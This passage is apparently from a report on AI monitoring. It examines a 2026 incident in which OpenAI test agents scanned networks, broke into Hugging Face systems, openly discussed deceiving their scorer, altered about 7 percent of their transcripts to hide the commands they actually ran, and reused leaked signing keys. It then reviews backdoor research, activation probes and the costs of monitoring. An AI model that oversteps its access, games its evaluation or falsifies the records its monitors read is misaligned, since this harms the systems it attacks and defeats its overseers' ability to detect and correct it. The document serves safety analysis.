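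The developers had several chances to discover the behaviour before it did serious harm. In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's first alarm came from a system that uses a language model to sort through security data. The table lists the main alarms.

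| Date in 2026 | What raised the alarm | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI security tool detected a scan of network ports | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Artifactory had stopped working under the agents' activity | OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found; tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face's security monitoring detected the intrusion | Hugging Face disclosed it publicly |
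| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool detected unusual requests involving identities and permissions | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion the next day and stopped the evaluation |

All four alarms came from the agents' effects on computer systems, not from their activations or written reasoning. OpenAI had monitored the reasoning mainly when staff used its models for coding, and much less in research experiments. Yet the reasoning contained plenty of evidence, including open discussion of deceiving the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. When OpenAI later searched the reasoning from earlier training runs, it found that unauthorised probing of infrastructure had increased during training because it sometimes earned a reward.

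The premise therefore held in a weak form. The developers had already named the general problem, and signs of this instance were readable weeks in advance. But the developers were not monitoring the signs systematically, and the people who saw some of them did not treat them as urgent. A better detector would not have helped on 27 June, because staff had already identified the message board and decided that the evaluation could continue.

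OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company was judging its own system after learning what to look for. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, and their agreement with the company put the effectiveness of its safeguards out of scope. They could not run the internal model that had led the attack, so they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read them.

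The agents had altered about 7 percent of those transcripts, using a method they had developed to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. All of these alterations were apparently small tests. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters for any monitor that reads only an agent's actions. The agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning. They could not have changed the record of their activations from inside their containers without also breaking into the computers running the model, so an activation probe would have had reliable input here.

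To prevent another incident, OpenAI plans to extend its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation, strengthen isolation, and respond faster to alarms. The plan does not mention activation probes. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, became harder to monitor. If that continues, the case for probes will grow stronger, because the plan relies on the reasoning being readable.

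### From small models to frontier systems

The evidence on planted backdoors comes mostly from much smaller models. Researchers tested most methods for finding or removing a backdoor on models with at most 14 billion parameters. The few larger tests include limited-parameter finetuning on a 35-billion-parameter model and DeCNIP's repair of a 70-billion-parameter model. The audits in AuditBench also used 70-billion-parameter models. The developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT do not publish the sizes of their current models, but the largest open model on which Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors has about a trillion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as a 14-billion-parameter model.

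Monitoring has far better support at large scale than the other tasks. Probes have worked on open models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and developers now build them for commercial systems. It is unclear whether discovery and removal would work better or worse on larger models. The sleeper agents' backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models, which suggests that removal may become harder. But lie detectors tended to work better on more capable models, so the internal signs of some behaviours may become clearer.

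The cost of a monitoring programme has three main parts. Let k be the number of behaviours and n the number of model checkpoints that need inspection. For each behaviour, D is the cost of defining it and collecting examples, and V is the cost of fitting and validating a detector on one checkpoint. R is the cost of running one detector on all the traffic. Then

total cost = kD + knV + kR

R is very small for linear probes. Anthropic estimates that even 100 probes would take about 38 million operations per token, less than half a percent of what a separate 4-billion-parameter monitor needs.

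D is much larger. For cyberattacks alone, Google's team needed prompts labelled by security experts, nine kinds of test data, and 100 training runs of each probe to find the best version. When a new model appears, developers can reuse labelled examples, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their transcripts, but they have to fit and test the probe again because it reads the activations of one particular model.

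The middle term grows fastest because it multiplies behaviours by checkpoints. Suppose a company monitors 20 behaviours in four model versions a year and inspects ten checkpoints of each version. That requires 800 validations a year. At two working days each, they would occupy about seven people full time. A large developer could easily afford this, but might be tempted to save work by inspecting only the models it plans to release.

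The Hugging Face incident is a strong argument against saving effort this way. The model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found signing keys left by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. A developer also has to know which models exist before it can inspect them, and OpenAI found another checkpoint still in use even after it had reported shutting down the whole family of prototypes.

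Refusals also add up across monitoring systems. If a company ran 20 systems like Anthropic's, each for a different kind of misuse, and each independently flagged 0.05 percent of queries, together they would flag about 1 percent, or roughly 100,000 queries a day for a service that receives 10 million.

Language-model monitors need far more computation per token than probes, but a developer can make them look for a new behaviour by adding a sentence to their instructions and testing the result. After the intrusion, OpenAI listed data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards among the things its monitors should look for. A probe for each of these would need labelled examples, and a developer has none from real use before the first incident of a new kind.
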